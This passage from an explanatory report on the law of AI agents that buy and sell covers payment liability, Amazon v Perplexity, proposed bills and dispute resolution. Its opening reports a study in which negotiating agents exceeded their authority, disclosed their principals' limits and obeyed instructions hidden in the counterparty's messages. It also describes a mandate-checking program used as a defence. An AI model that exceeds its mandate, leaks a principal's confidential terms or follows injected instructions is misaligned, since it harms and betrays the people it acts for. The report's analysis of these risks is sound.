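48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Most of these agreements would probably still bind the principal. For example, a buyer's agent that tells the seller its limit is bargaining badly, but this doesn't cancel the sale. Liu's most careful rule-based agent captured 70 per cent of the available gain on average, and adding one sentence that revealed its limit reduced this to zero.

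When one side hid instructions in its messages, the other side's agent also obeyed them in 5 to 57 per cent of negotiations. A seller that plants such an instruction would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, if the buyer kept the message.

The rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models, because Liu tested none of them and ran the others with extended reasoning off or set low. The scenarios are also synthetic, and the opponent exploits a revealed limit more aggressively than current language models tend to. The result for a simple program that checked each binding step against the mandate is still useful whatever the model. On the one model where Liu tried it, the program removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets, because it didn't read the messages.

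### Who bears the loss when the agent pays

An agent that exceeds its mandate may also have paid already. American payment law then depends heavily on whether the payment was authorised.

Federal law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the holder received no benefit. A buyer that gives its agent the card details has probably given it apparent authority, even if the agent spends 1,300 dollars instead of 1,100.

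The rules for transfers from a consumer's bank account have a similar effect. Their protection excludes payments by someone the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If the agent is instead treated as a tool, the payment is the consumer's own. Either way, the legal protection against theft is unlikely to cover payments by an agent that the consumer gave access to the account.

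Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most wire transfers and other business payment orders. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss even from an unauthorised order. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither through anyone it had trusted with its payments nor through access obtained from a source it controlled. A company would find that very hard to prove if its own agent sent the order with the company's credentials.

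| How the buyer paid | If a thief made the payment | If the seller never delivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card | The holder owes at most 50 dollars | A consumer can dispute the bill, while a business depends mainly on the card network's rules |
| Consumer debit or bank transfer | The consumer owes up to 50 or 500 dollars if it reports the theft in time | Federal transfer law gives no refund, though a debit card network might |
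| Business wire | Often the business, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | The buyer has to claim against the seller |
| Stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency | Usually the owner | The buyer has to claim against the seller unless an escrow holds the tokens |

The same rules can also expose merchants to losses. If a cardholder denies having authorised a payment, the card system can reverse it through a chargeback, leaving the merchant with the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the merchant must then produce enough evidence that the payment was authorised and authenticated, which is difficult if an agent paid. Merchants may respond by blocking agents altogether. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* also treats how existing laws apply to agents' payments as unsettled.

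### Providers' terms and a bill in Congress

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest model providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such terms, a seller whose agent fails because of a fault in its model could owe the buyer 1,400 dollars for a missing file and recover nothing from the provider.

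These terms bind the provider and its customer. They don't remove any negligence claim the buyer may have against the provider, since the buyer never agreed to them. But that claim is weak for a purely financial loss, so in practice the seller bears the cost. A seller should allow for this in its price or buy insurance.

Congress may shift some liability back to developers, though for a different kind of harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The federal and state attorneys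 general could sue to stop offences.

The bill was still pending when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. It wouldn't help a buyer whose dataset never arrived, but it could matter if a seller's agent broke into somebody's database to find the missing values.

### Amazon v Perplexity

The most prominent American lawsuit about a shopping agent concerns a third party's right to refuse it access. Perplexity sells Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and in November 2025 sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

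On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. Customers had given the agents permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

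On 4 August, that court cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions. Smith therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

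*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September. Amazon then continued with an amended complaint. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed parts of that complaint on 1 December but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead.

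Smith limited the August ruling to the meaning of "access" in these statutes and to the facts before the court, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one shopping, the user may also be the one who breaks those terms. A principal should therefore check whether a marketplace permits agents before sending one there.

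Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different answer in his AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft on 29 June and described in Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. It would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to admit, on fair terms, agents that their users choose. Those agents would owe their users fiduciary duties. The Federal Trade Commission would also keep a register of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The fiduciary duties would protect an agent's own principal, while a counterparty would gain more from the register if an entry identified a company it could sue.

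### Building the legal layer or waiting for the courts

Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association and David Hoffman, a law professor, argue that trade by AI agents is growing without the legal infrastructure that other trade relies on. The association summarises their 2026 paper in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* They argue that online shopping became dependable because people remained central to consent, accountability and enforcement, and they don't expect the market to produce a substitute by itself. They warn that if companies wait, courts and regulators will apply doctrines made for people, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results.

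Part of the problem is the lack of an ordinary paper trail. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* points out that human deals routinely leave messages, drafts and retained copies. Scale is another difficulty. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), McCormack and Hoffman discuss class actions over a single error that agents repeat in thousands or millions of transactions. They also discuss companies that become bound by ratifying their agents' agreements. A company that routinely accepts deliveries without checking its agent's contracts could become bound this way, although ratification normally requires that the company knew the important facts.

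The association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 as a partial remedy. American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors. For the dataset deal, it could work like this:

1. The seller publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file points to the seller's legal terms, which can name the governing law and the way to resolve disputes.
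2. The buyer's agent finds the file, reads the terms and computes their hash.
3. The payment record includes that hash.
4. If a dispute arises, both sides can show which version of the terms applied.

This resembles Grigg's Ricardian contract, with a standard location for the document. It is easy to adopt because any company with a web server can publish the file.

The protocol doesn't make the terms fair or prove that the buyer's agent had authority to accept them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack says the protocol will not solve every legal problem. According to the episode's summary, it doesn't cover model mistakes or agents' authority. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* adds that the protocol doesn't determine whether an agreement is enforceable.

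Its promoters sometimes claim more than the standard provides. An early comparison in Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* credits it with escrow and dispute resolution, but credits none of seven rival systems with either. The core described in Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* is one file with one required field, so somebody still has to hold the money and hear the dispute. The association also sells arbitration, so it stands to gain if contracts name a forum, though the need for one is real.

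Others think judges can manage with existing law. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that a court can bind the human behind a machine without deciding whether the machine has intent or legal personhood. The firm does expect trouble over when and how an agent accepted particular terms, because the human acts that courts look for are now spread over time and across several systems. Hoffman himself notes that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time.

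The cases so far support this view for large disputes. Judges in Singapore, Canada and the United States all reached workable decisions without a new law of AI agents. But the process was slow: the final ruling in *Quoine* came almost three years after the trades, and the Amazon case is still at an early stage after more than a year. Few people will spend that long litigating over a 1,000-dollar dataset, so courts may never hear enough small cases to settle the rules that small deals need. Gradual case law and standard records can work together, since a judge can apply existing doctrine more easily when a deal's terms are certain.

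### Choosing the court and the law

Suppose the buyer is a company in California, the seller is a company in Singapore, and their contract has no clause on disputes. The buyer could sue at home, but it would have to show that the Californian court has power over the seller, and then ask a court in Singapore to enforce the judgment. Suing in Singapore would avoid the second step but require a lawyer there. Either option could easily cost more than the deal is worth.

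The location of the agents' computers doesn't help much in deciding where a claim can be brought. Under the UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts, which Singapore has joined, a company doesn't have a place of business somewhere merely because its equipment is there. Running an agent in an Irish data centre therefore doesn't by itself give a Singaporean seller a place of business in Ireland.

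The contract should name each principal by its registered name and address, choose a governing law and specify a court or arbitration service. Arbitration has a clear advantage across borders because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign awards. The buyer could then use a single award to pursue the seller's assets, if any, in several countries.

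An arbitration clause can fail for the same reason as the rest of the contract. If the buyer claims that its agent had no authority to sign the contract, it can make the same claim about the arbitration clause, and a court may have to decide that question before arbitration can proceed. The principals can avoid this by signing a short agreement themselves, before their agents trade, to arbitrate disputes over any deal the agents make.

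In the European Union, consumers can normally sue a foreign business in their home country's courts if the business directed its trade to that country, and the business can't remove that right in its standard terms. A marketplace that serves European consumers would therefore need to let them bring claims locally, even if every agent on it had accepted arbitration in Singapore.
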